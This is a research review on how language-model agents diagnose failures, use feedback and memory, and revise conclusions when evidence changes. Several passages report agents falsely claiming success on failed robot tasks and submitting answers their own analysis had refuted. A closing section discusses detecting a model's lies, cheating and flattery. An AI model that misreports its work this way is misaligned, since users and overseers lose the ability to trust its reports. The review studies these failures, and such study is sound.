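A third agent, which knew about the lid, closed its empty gripper and lowered it slowly over the box. The gripper also stopped at 6.1 centimetres. The agent then pushed the lid off and put every cube where it belonged.

The second agent had the same measurement as the third but explained it away. It guessed that the cube was on the floor of the box, then treated the guess as something it had seen. Explaining away evidence was common. When the GPT and Opus agents missed a cause, they blamed an imprecise movement in 51% of attempts and treated the oddity as a normal part of the scene in 33%. On this task and one other, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. Telling Opus to verify every goal before finishing raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

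*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison without a robot. In one of its four environments, the agent must switch on a set of lights, but each light responds only if certain others are on or off, and the agent must discover these conditions by trial and error. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 44% of runs, compared with 82% for people. It succeeded every time when it was given the rules. On a task about repairing incompatible software packages, knowing the rules raised its success rate from 66% to 97%.

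But knowing the rules did not help in the fourth environment, where the agent plans a power grid's daily output while the efficiency of wind and solar power rises and falls in hidden cycles. Gemini's success rate was lower with the rules (17%) than without them (30%). People succeeded only 25% of the time, so this task is hard for reasons beyond finding the rules.

Xu and colleagues also read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and recorded the errors in each, sometimes more than one. In 38 runs, the agent had settled too early on an explanation or strategy. For example, suppose light 3 turns on only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that turns on light 2 and then light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters, and will be unable to explain why light 3 later fails to turn on when light 1 is on. In 27 runs, the agent had found useful information but failed to use it later. It repeated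 invalid actions in 13 runs and planned badly in only 2.

An agent can therefore be stuck without visibly repeating itself. A test that counted only repeated actions would have missed at least 34 of these 47 failures. Models that often repeated an action in the same state without progress succeeded less often, but failure may cause some of the repetition, because an agent that cannot solve a task has more time to repeat itself.

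### Feedback that models do not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail to correct a mistake even after receiving a good explanation of it, which suggests that diagnosis is not the whole problem. The paper tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, using the correct answer and, for some sets of questions, a full solution. Software removed the answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model then tried again, given all its earlier answers and the feedback, for up to ten rounds.

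The researchers compared each model's final accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback properly. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the target, or about five to seven problems. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 percentage points.

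Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 had still not corrected after ten rounds. On four sets of questions, between 63% and 100% of these errors were cases where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude had not followed it. The percentages cover only the problems left unsolved at the end, so they do not mean that Claude ignored most of the feedback it received.

The clearest evidence of persistence comes from multiple-choice questions. A model that is told only when it is wrong can answer a four-option question within four tries by eliminating options. The models often kept returning to one or two options instead. Jiang and colleagues found that neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which errors would persist, and that different models got stuck on different questions.

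This does not fit easily with Opus's 93% in LEAF. One reason may be that Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than any that Jiang and colleagues tested. The feedback in LEAF was also different, because it was a fact about the scene that the agent could use to build its own plan. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the feedback was criticism of the model's reasoning, and every earlier wrong answer was still in the context. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

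For weaker agents, the main problem may instead be carrying out a plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) examines planning and execution separately in agents that run on three small models and do tasks on live websites. The agents' plans were often reasonable, and their largest problem was turning a step into the right clicks and entries. This agrees with Sonnet's results in LEAF, since knowing the cause of a failure is of limited use to an agent that can't reliably make the fix. Still, one round of replanning, in which the agent first judged whether its old plan was worth saving, raised the success rate.

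### Finding a second way to reach the same goal

A correct diagnosis may rule out an approach without suggesting another. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, May 2026) studies how agents find alternatives, using ten text-based puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Every stage of a puzzle has four solutions that work in different ways. To deal with a beehive, for instance, the agent can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke, call an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. The agent gets four attempts, and the researchers block any solution it used in an earlier one.

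Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 30 of the 56 solutions (53.6%), followed by GPT-5.4 with 27. People found 79.9% on average. Park and colleagues describe a common error they call mechanism shift failure, in which the agent changes tools but keeps relying on the same principle. For example, when faced with a rusty gate, Claude listed many ideas, including detergent, a metal pipe and a coin, but all of them were ways to loosen or force the same gate.

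The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The agents could see only their last ten steps, but the strongest ones averaged about 27 steps per attempt, so an agent might retry something because it could no longer see that it had failed earlier. Solutions that the puzzle's designers had not thought of also received no credit.

### When a record of failure helps

Remembering a failure could help an agent avoid repeating it, or could lead the agent to persist with a bad idea. Xie and colleagues tested which parts of the record of a failure matter, using the 57 versions of resetting tasks on which Opus had failed its first attempt.

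| What the agent kept between attempts | Versions solved within two more attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything, including its own reasoning and notes | 36 of 57 |
| The robot's replies, camera images and verdicts | 29 of 57 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 22 of 57 |
| Nothing | 14 of 57 |

More memory consistently improved results. Opus succeeded with the full record on 23 versions where retries without memory failed, while retries without memory succeeded on only one version where the full record failed. The robot's replies helped because they contained measurements, such as the height at which the arm stopped, that an image may not show. Opus's own reasoning may have added little, since the gap between the top two rows is small, but there is no sign that it did harm.

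In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), agents with memory did better on average than a standard agent without it, despite the paper's title. Agents practised on household, shopping and science simulations for ten rounds and were then tested on new tasks. Some kept raw records of their actions and the results, some kept rules and summaries they drew from those records, and some kept both. Across three open models and the three simulations, average success was about 41% for the standard agent, 53.5% with raw records, 49.0% with rules and summaries, and 49.3% with both.

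So the title overstates the result. Agents given raw records alone or rules alone did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and simulation. Adding rules to the records, however, lowered success in seven of the nine.

Wang and colleagues suspect that agents relearn mistaken rules from their own records. An agent follows a bad rule, the record of that run contains the resulting actions, and the agent draws the same rule from the record, even if someone has deleted the original. Their evidence for this is weak. They flagged a rule as harmful if runs that used it succeeded less often than runs that did not, and found that rules derived from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged too. But if an agent mostly retrieves certain rules for difficult tasks, those rules and the ones derived from them will look harmful regardless of their content.

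In a direct test, wrong rules did only a little immediate harm. On 30 tasks that involved operating apps, a Qwen model succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task.

The two studies mostly differ in what stays true from one attempt to the next. A retry in LEAF uses the same scene, so the fact that the arm stopped at 6.1 centimetres is still useful. In the other study, the next task is new. A record of an earlier run remains accurate, but a rule is meant to apply to other tasks and may depend on something that has changed.

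The same distinction matters within a single task. An agent might observe that the arm stopped at 6.1 centimetres and conclude that the cube is on the floor of the box. An agent that inherits only this conclusion, and takes it as fact, has no reason to look for a lid, but one that also has the measurement can return to it if it doubts the first explanation. A record is therefore most likely to help when the situation has not changed and the agent can tell what it observed from what it inferred, and most likely to prolong an error when it contains only the inference. Neither study tested this directly, since neither swapped true and false conclusions within otherwise identical records of a failed attempt.

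A model can also do worse when its record of earlier turns is too long. In the software-repair task, Xu and colleagues varied how many past turns Gemini 3 Pro could see. It succeeded in 70.8% of runs with the last 50 turns, 76.7% with 100, 70.0% with 150 and 65.8% with 200. A smaller open model also did best with 100. The differences are modest, but they are consistent with the 27 failed runs in which Gemini had the information it needed and did not use it.

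### Remedies and their measured effects

The crudest remedy is to forbid answers the model has already given, though a new answer can still come from the same faulty reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any the model had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. Making the models' output more random barely helped. Discarding repeated answers worked better, but accuracy stayed below the target.

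Park and colleagues tried to change the model's reasoning with a method that lists failed actions for each object. After repeated failures with one object, the model proposes two to four actions, given only the scene, its tools and the available moves. It is then given the goal and the failures again and chooses among its proposals. The idea is that a model given the goal from the start discards unusual options before properly considering them.

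With GPT-5.4, the list of failures alone raised the solutions found from 27 to 33 of 56, and the full method raised them to 38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 30 to 41. The list probably helps in part by making up for the ten-step memory, so an agent that can see its whole history might gain less from it. The further gain from 33 to 38 is better evidence that generating ideas separately helps, although it comes from one model and ten puzzles.

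For agents that learn across tasks, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping raw records, writing fresh guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discarding it afterwards. This averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records alone. In a more direct comparison, they changed only whether the agent discarded or stored its guidance. Discarding it raised success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% for a Llama model, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for a Qwen model.

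LEAF-Lite is the remedy that addresses traps most directly. Xie and colleagues wrote five rules from their analysis of failures and added them to the agent's prompt:

- Test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything hard to undo.
- Look again after every release, and check each goal before declaring the task finished.
- After completing a step, check that the earlier steps are still intact.
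- After a failed attempt, write down what happened, then change at least one important choice, such as the object, the order or the direction. A change of speed, force or small distance is not enough.
- Treat a movement that stops short as a sign that some belief about the scene is wrong.

The fourth rule is in effect an instruction to try a structurally different approach, and it also calls for factual notes. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the rules raised success on the first attempt from 47.5% to 52.5%, and success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%, so most of the benefit came after a failure. Of the versions it first failed, the agent went on to solve 45 of 57 with the rules, compared with 33 of 63 without them. It also used about 30% fewer tokens with the rules.

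The rules also cut false claims of success from 22% to 14% and raised the rate at which the agent restored steps it had accidentally undone from 25% to 60%. Agents without the rules rarely recheck finished work. When Opus, GPT-6 Astra or Sonnet spoiled an earlier step with a later movement, they fully repaired the damage in at most a third of attempts.

An earlier system, RPent, required the agent to change a named choice on every retry and reached an 84.2% success rate within three attempts. LEAF-Lite solved eight task versions that RPent did not, and failed one that RPent solved. That difference is barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats three versions of the same task as unrelated. RPent's rate of false success claims was 28%, higher than with no added system, so making an agent vary its choices does not by itself make it check the result.

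The LEAF-Lite result is weak mainly because Xie and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on these 40 tasks and then tested them on the same 40. The rules name no task or object, but the one about movements that stop short describes the clear-lid failure almost exactly. They also tested the five rules only as a set and with a single model. A fair test would use new traps. It would also include tasks where the first approach was sound and failed only because of a slip, since an agent that must change an important choice could abandon a plan that would have worked on the next try.

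## Whether models withdraw conclusions when the evidence goes against them

An agent that analyses data may get a result that contradicts its conclusion and submit the conclusion anyway, because the result doesn't interrupt its plan the way a robot arm stopping short would. Researchers have studied this by reading records of agents' work and by changing the evidence to see whether the conclusion changes too.

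### Coding the reasoning of research agents

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran research agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly require following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

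The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code 626 records of these runs, known as traces. The model labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, and linked them, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. Software searched the resulting diagrams for fixed patterns. A hypothesis with no link to a test counts as untested, and a result that leads to no judgement or hypothesis counts as ignored.

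By this coding, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and replaced a hypothesis because of evidence in 26%. In 71%, they never revised a hypothesis.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

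### What the percentages count

The 26% is a share of traces rather than of refutations, so the other 74% includes traces in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. The results for each model also include the share of traces in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, which better measures whether models withdraw conclusions when the evidence goes against them.

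| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored at least one result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Replaced a hypothesis because of evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude's traces more often included a replaced hypothesis than an unresolved contradiction. It performed best of the three on the tasks but ignored results in the largest share of traces. This may be partly because it made more tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused. A trace with one unused result out of thirty counts the same as a trace in which the agent used no results.

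The coding rules may inflate the 68% further. Every tool response counts as evidence, but the rules include no direct link from a result to the next test, so an agent that reads a result and silently takes the right next step can count as having ignored it. This could explain why the rate was highest, at 82%, in domains that mainly require following a procedure, and lowest, at 60%, where agents had to test hypotheses. The labelling model also had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss a result that the agent used much later.

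One of the published examples of ignored evidence is debatable. The agent received a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one. It wrote twice that it was looking at the list, then tested a molecule of its own choosing. Ríos-García and colleagues classify this as failing to use the list, but it could also be classified as using the list badly.

Three experts reviewed the coding of 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with the labelling model on 95.7%. But they judged almost every label correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly all the judgements are the same, and an adjusted version gave 0.853. The main worry is that the model may have missed links, because evidence counts as ignored when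 a link is missing. The experts apparently checked only the labels and links that the model had produced, so neither figure shows how often that happened.

The study also has no human comparison group, although it concludes that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would. Chemists who solved the same problems while thinking aloud might also leave results unmentioned, especially routine ones. The agents' 68% rate of ignored evidence would be unremarkable if the same coding found 60% in the chemists' traces, but it would indicate a serious deficit if the coding found 10%.

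### Removing or reversing the evidence

An experiment can avoid these coding problems by changing the data and checking only the agent's answer and what it reports about that answer. Zhang and Li did this with data files in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), much as Abbas and colleagues did with dates in cited passages. Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells from the BAISBench benchmark.

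For each question, they made three edited versions of the data. One was a harmless edit that shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers. Another removed the evidence for the right answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They recalculated the relevant statistic on every file to confirm each edit had worked.

One question asks which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon, and the right answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and reversed it by swapping the gene's values with those of PAX7, another of the four options. When PECAM1 was missing, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it was "not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. In 16 runs by six agents, every agent still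 chose PECAM1 after it was deleted, and agents still chose it in 11 runs after the swap.

The table shows the results for all 18 questions. Evidence-grounded accuracy, in the last column, counts a run only if the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or says the question can't be answered from the data when the evidence is withdrawn, and gives the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

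| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

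After harmless edits to the files, 98% of the Claude agents' answers stayed the same, matching the rate when the agents were rerun on identical files. When the evidence was withdrawn, the agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs they said that the data could not decide the question, but 84% of the times they said this, they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they changed their answer to match it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

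Haiku's lead in the last column is partly an artefact of the scoring, because Haiku often changed its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to say that something was missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

The Claude agents' 77% credit after withdrawal is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the agents. The questions offered no way to decline, so an agent that had lost the evidence still had to choose an answer, and the models could answer 83% of the questions with no data. An agent that has used the data to rule out three options can also reasonably choose the fourth. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the withdrawal runs and never on intact data. Their credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

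The agents' reports were often more accurate than their answers. In each run, the agent had to state whether the data supported its answer. After a reversal, agents that had switched to the new answer claimed full support in 84% of runs, while agents that had kept the old one did so in 13%. A model can thus keep a conclusion that the evidence no longer supports and still report its support roughly accurately. Someone who reads only the conclusion won't know that the evidence no longer supports it.

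Language-model judges did not correct for this, even though they could read a condensed record of the agent's work. Because they graded against the original answer key, they nearly always scored a run that followed the reversed evidence below one that didn't. Telling the judges to mark down answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis mostly fixed the ranking.

### Whether the agents were right to distrust the data

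When a result contradicts established knowledge, scientists often suspect the result first. In another question, Zhang and Li altered the data to move the activity of the gene RHO, which encodes the light-sensitive protein of rods, from rod cells in the eye to cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 measured its activity at about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, concluded that the column looked mislabelled, and correctly answered "rods".

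A short calculation shows why this can be the correct inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dataset in 1,000 has a mislabelled gene, and that the chance of the textbooks being wrong about RHO is one in a million. Either would produce the same surprising measurement, so the measurement does nothing to separate them:

odds of mislabelling against a textbook error = (1/1,000) / (1/1,000,000) = 1,000 to 1

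The agent should therefore keep its view of rods and trust the file less. The conclusion would differ for a claim with weaker support, such as which cell type is most common in one group of patients.

Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, which is a failure even when the answer is right, because the reader needs to know that the data conflict with it. They also found that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). This second reply is weaker than it looks. Of the seven questions about proportions, the Claude agents followed the reversal every time on four and never on two, one of which allowed a second valid analysis. This suggests trouble with particular questions more than a general failure to follow the data.

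Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could do the analysis, and their knowledge of the genes had kept them from following it. But hiding the names also removed any reason to suspect the data, so their earlier resistance could have been either stubbornness or reasonable distrust.

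### Puzzles in which the justified belief can be computed

Invented puzzles avoid this dispute because models have no established knowledge about them. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), an early test of revision, gave about 30 models a series of premises in which a later one could undermine an earlier conclusion. The models generally struggled to revise their conclusions, and those that revised well often did worse when no revision was needed. A test that rewards only revision would therefore favour a model that revises too easily.

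*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, which tests both. In one of its two tasks, the model must work out a hidden rule that determines which sets of three numbers are acceptable. In the other, it must use instrument readings to find faults in an electric circuit. After each piece of evidence, the model must list every candidate rule or fault that is still possible, and software computes the correct list. In a simplified example of the first task, the three candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, and that their range is at most 5.

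| Turn | Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 is acceptable | Ascending; sum over 10; range at most 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 is acceptable | Ascending; range at most 5 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 9 is acceptable | Ascending |
| 4 | 2, 6, 20 is acceptable | Ascending |
| 5 | Correction: 1, 2, 3 is not acceptable | Sum over 10 |

A model fails to stay if it gives a wrong list at turn 4, which adds nothing new. It fails to update if it misses the change at turn 5, which removes the remaining rule and revives one that turn 2 had ruled out. The third error, failed isolation, occurs when a model gets the list right on its own but changes it after an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority without evidence.

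Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on two small Qwen models. The older one failed 97% to 99% of the puzzles of every kind. The newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, failed 43% to 47% of the puzzles where it should have kept its conclusion, 60% to 63% of those where it should have changed it, and 84% to 95% of those where it should have ignored irrelevant remarks. A puzzle counted as failed if any of three runs went wrong, so a 60% failure rate would correspond to about 26% for a single run if the runs failed independently. In a pilot test with distracting remarks, the larger models Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates of 20% to 47%.

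The more turns there were between the false evidence and its correction, the more often models failed to update. This is a bad sign for agents that work for hours, since they may discover a mistake long after they began to build on it.

Instructions on how to track the evidence helped the older model in places but made Qwen3.5-9B worse on several measures. Reinforcement learning worked much better. For each list the model gave, the reward was its overlap with the correct list:

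reward = rules on both lists / rules on either list

Training reduced failure rates by 70.9% overall, with average reductions of about 87% on the kind of puzzle a model had trained on and 55% on the other kind. After Qwen3.5-9B trained on the rule puzzles, its rate of wrongly abandoning a conclusion fell from 47% to 6%, and its rate of wrongly keeping one fell from 60% to 8%. It therefore avoided the trade-off that Wilie and colleagues had found. The models also became better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although their training had included none.

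In some failures, the model seemed to identify a justified rule but not act on it. When the researchers asked an untrained model to rank all the candidates, it sometimes ranked first a justified rule that it had left off its list. Xu and colleagues also measured how training had changed the models' internal state, then added the average change to the internal state of the untrained models while they ran. This alone reduced failures by 46.1%, so part of the improvement was available without new training.

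BeliefTrack makes clear what counts as evidence, and every piece of evidence is decisive. Real evidence is often hard to identify and inconclusive. For example, a user's remark may be pressure or a legitimate correction. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could stop responding to real feedback.

### Answers that a model rejects when asked separately

A model can also have grounds to withdraw an answer without new evidence. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", yet give a different birthplace when asked separately where Clinton was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected such cases from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted each wrong answer as the model's own reply and let the model continue writing to see whether it would withdraw the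 answer.

The models rarely withdrew conclusions when the evidence went against them. On questions that set two conditions, such as a profession and a birthplace, they withdrew between 11% and 26% of their wrong answers. On questions that asked for the child of a named parent, they withdrew 2% to 15%. The answers they withdrew were usually wrong.

Models sometimes fail to withdraw wrong answers because they stop writing before they can reconsider. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the two-condition questions. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding the word made no difference on the questions about parents.

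Yang and Jia trained probes on the models' internal states to separate true answers from false ones in unrelated quizzes. They used the probe's score as a measure of the model's belief in its answer at that moment. The score predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The models apparently treated many of these answers as true when they gave them, although they could state the contradicting fact when asked. The research agents, by contrast, had stated the problem in writing before they ignored it.

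Changing this internal belief changed how often the models withdrew their answers. When Yang and Jia shifted the models' state towards "false" at the last word of the answer, the models withdrew more than 70% of all answers, and withdrawals almost disappeared when the shift was towards "true". But the shift did not make the models better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. In the version with the added "is", Llama withdrew 97% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, but only about half of all the answers it withdrew were wrong, the same proportion as if it had withdrawn every answer.

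Training on examples improved the judgement itself. Llama then withdrew 85% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, and 78% of its withdrawals were justified. The probe's scores also matched the facts more closely. Yang and Jia did not test reasoning models, which often stop to take back something they have said, so the low withdrawal rates before training probably do not apply to the leading models of 2026.

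### Making agents record hypotheses and evidence

Agents might revise more reliably if they had to write down what they believe and why. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses to record each hypothesis, assign it a probability and attach evidence. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or higher, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or lower.

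They tested the protocol on questions about why certain compounds prefer certain crystal structures. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on the atoms' electrons, lowered it to 0.14 after testing and marked the explanation as refuted. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, lowered that to 0.18 and marked it as refuted too. A human researcher can see which result led to each change, and this would be hard to reconstruct from an ordinary log.

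It is less clear whether the protocol makes agents revise more. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that plans, acts and replans, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never updated a stated belief. With the protocol, the agent's next step after recording evidence was a belief update 78% of the time. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because attaching evidence counts as a belief update whenever it changes the probability, and only the agent with the protocol had a tool for doing this. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without stating a probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

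In the records, the agent never overturned a hypothesis it had first rated above 0.7. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. The agent also decides whether evidence is trustworthy enough to count, so it could dismiss a result that contradicts a favoured hypothesis without breaking any rules.

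*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on results. Its agents write each hypothesis as a structural causal model, a diagram of what affects what, with equations that produce numerical predictions. An agent keeps several competing models and chooses the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It records the predictions before running the experiment, then revises the part of each model that failed. It discards any revised model that contradicts earlier results.

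In one simulated world, an agent began with a law in which force weakened in proportion to distance. This law overestimated the force at medium range, so by round 30 the agent had added a term that made the force fall off faster. Errors remained at very short range, and by round 59 the agent had changed how the law treats small distances, arriving at the true law. Both revisions changed the form of the law rather than just adjusting a constant.

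With GPT-5.5, the system scored 75% for its explanations of 22 simulated worlds with unusual physical laws. Zhao and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of the agent | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system, with six competing models | 75% |
| Rewrites its models freely instead of revising the part that failed | 71% |
| Keeps only one model | 63% |
| Ordinary agent without the system | 52% |
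| Writes its hypotheses in prose | 48% |
| Chooses experiments at random | 47% |

Writing hypotheses in prose gave no advantage over the ordinary agent. An equation predicts a specific number, so a failed prediction is hard to explain away, whereas a sentence can often be reinterpreted to fit the result. This is a reason to doubt the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, whose hypotheses are sentences, although it links them to evidence in ways that the prose version of EvoSCM may not have.

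EvoSCM raised scores substantially without changing the model, which gives some reason to doubt Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that better harnesses alone cannot repair agents' reasoning. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in their agents' success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the harness, but they compared just two simple harnesses, neither of which made the agent keep explicit hypotheses. EvoSCM's gains may come more from better experiments than from a greater willingness to abandon hypotheses, since choosing experiments at random removed the whole advantage. Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM only in simulations, where experiments are easy to run and the agent has little reason to suspect that the data are wrong.

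## Designs that would test both abilities together

None of the studies so far asked an agent where a failed assumption came from and then checked whether it gave up the assumption. Much of what such an experiment needs already exists, including Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's reports with outside observers' guesses.

### Adding an observer

A proposal from August 2026, which did not include results, would restore that comparison in research on language models. A system whose memory lasts across sessions would predict its own later choices, such as whether it will hold a position under pressure. Outside observers would predict the same choices from its transcripts, using more of its history than the system retains.

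It concerns future behaviour, so applying it to sources is a new step, though a small one. A second model reads the same transcript and guesses where each claim came from:

self-knowledge = model's source accuracy − observer's source accuracy

A few studies of models had already used observers. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them and announces a fever. Models did as well judging another model's sentences as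 judging their own, but because all of them scored at about chance, the tie shows only that the task was too hard.

An outside reader can also detect a model's misbehaviour better than the model itself can. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared ways of detecting lies, cheating and flattery by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Asking the model directly scored 0.776, where 0.5 is chance, while an outside reader, a more capable model given the transcript, scored 0.828. Training the Qwen model to answer questions about its own behaviour, in a role separate from the assistant, raised its score to 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same questions scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the trained role used something in Qwen's internal state. But both larger models also scored below the outside reader, which had no such training, so the comparison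 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The result can depend on the choice of observer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would explain. People seem to differ, since Morris and colleagues found that observers demographically similar to the decider were no more accurate than others.

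One observer should therefore be a fresh copy of the tested model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) proposes adding two other observers, a stronger model and a classifier trained on the visible text, and requiring the tested model to beat the best of the three. Ferrara's experiments used only the fresh copy.

The observer also needs the same information and instructions as the model it describes. In *The Quine Test* (2026), a model's descriptions of itself reproduced its choices better than another model's descriptions did, with scores of 0.904 and 0.771. When both models wrote from the same kind of record under the same prompt, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.852 and 0.846.

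*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that Nisbett and Wilson's studies compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. Experiments on models can avoid this problem. A researcher can't rerun a person's decision with one detail changed, but can save a model's session and run it many times with and without a particular sentence.

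However, an observer is useless if the transcript reveals the answer. If the transcript contains the documents, the observer can search them for the sentence, and both models will score close to 100%. Tracing a failure through a real log is much harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents, in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

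### Games that reward self-knowledge

A model's reports about itself may omit information it has, or sound plausible without being based on any. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids such reports by adapting tests that psychologists designed for animals. The model plays a game that it can win only by using information about itself.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It tries to maximise the team's correct answers, and can judge the teammate's ability from a record of 50 earlier questions. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had identified these questions in an earlier test. Ackerman also controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as a question's topic and length.

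Many models passed on the right questions more often than those clues explained, but the effect was small. The largest correlation among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets. Still, the models' choices in the game mostly tracked their uncertainty better than their stated confidence did, and depended less on visible clues.

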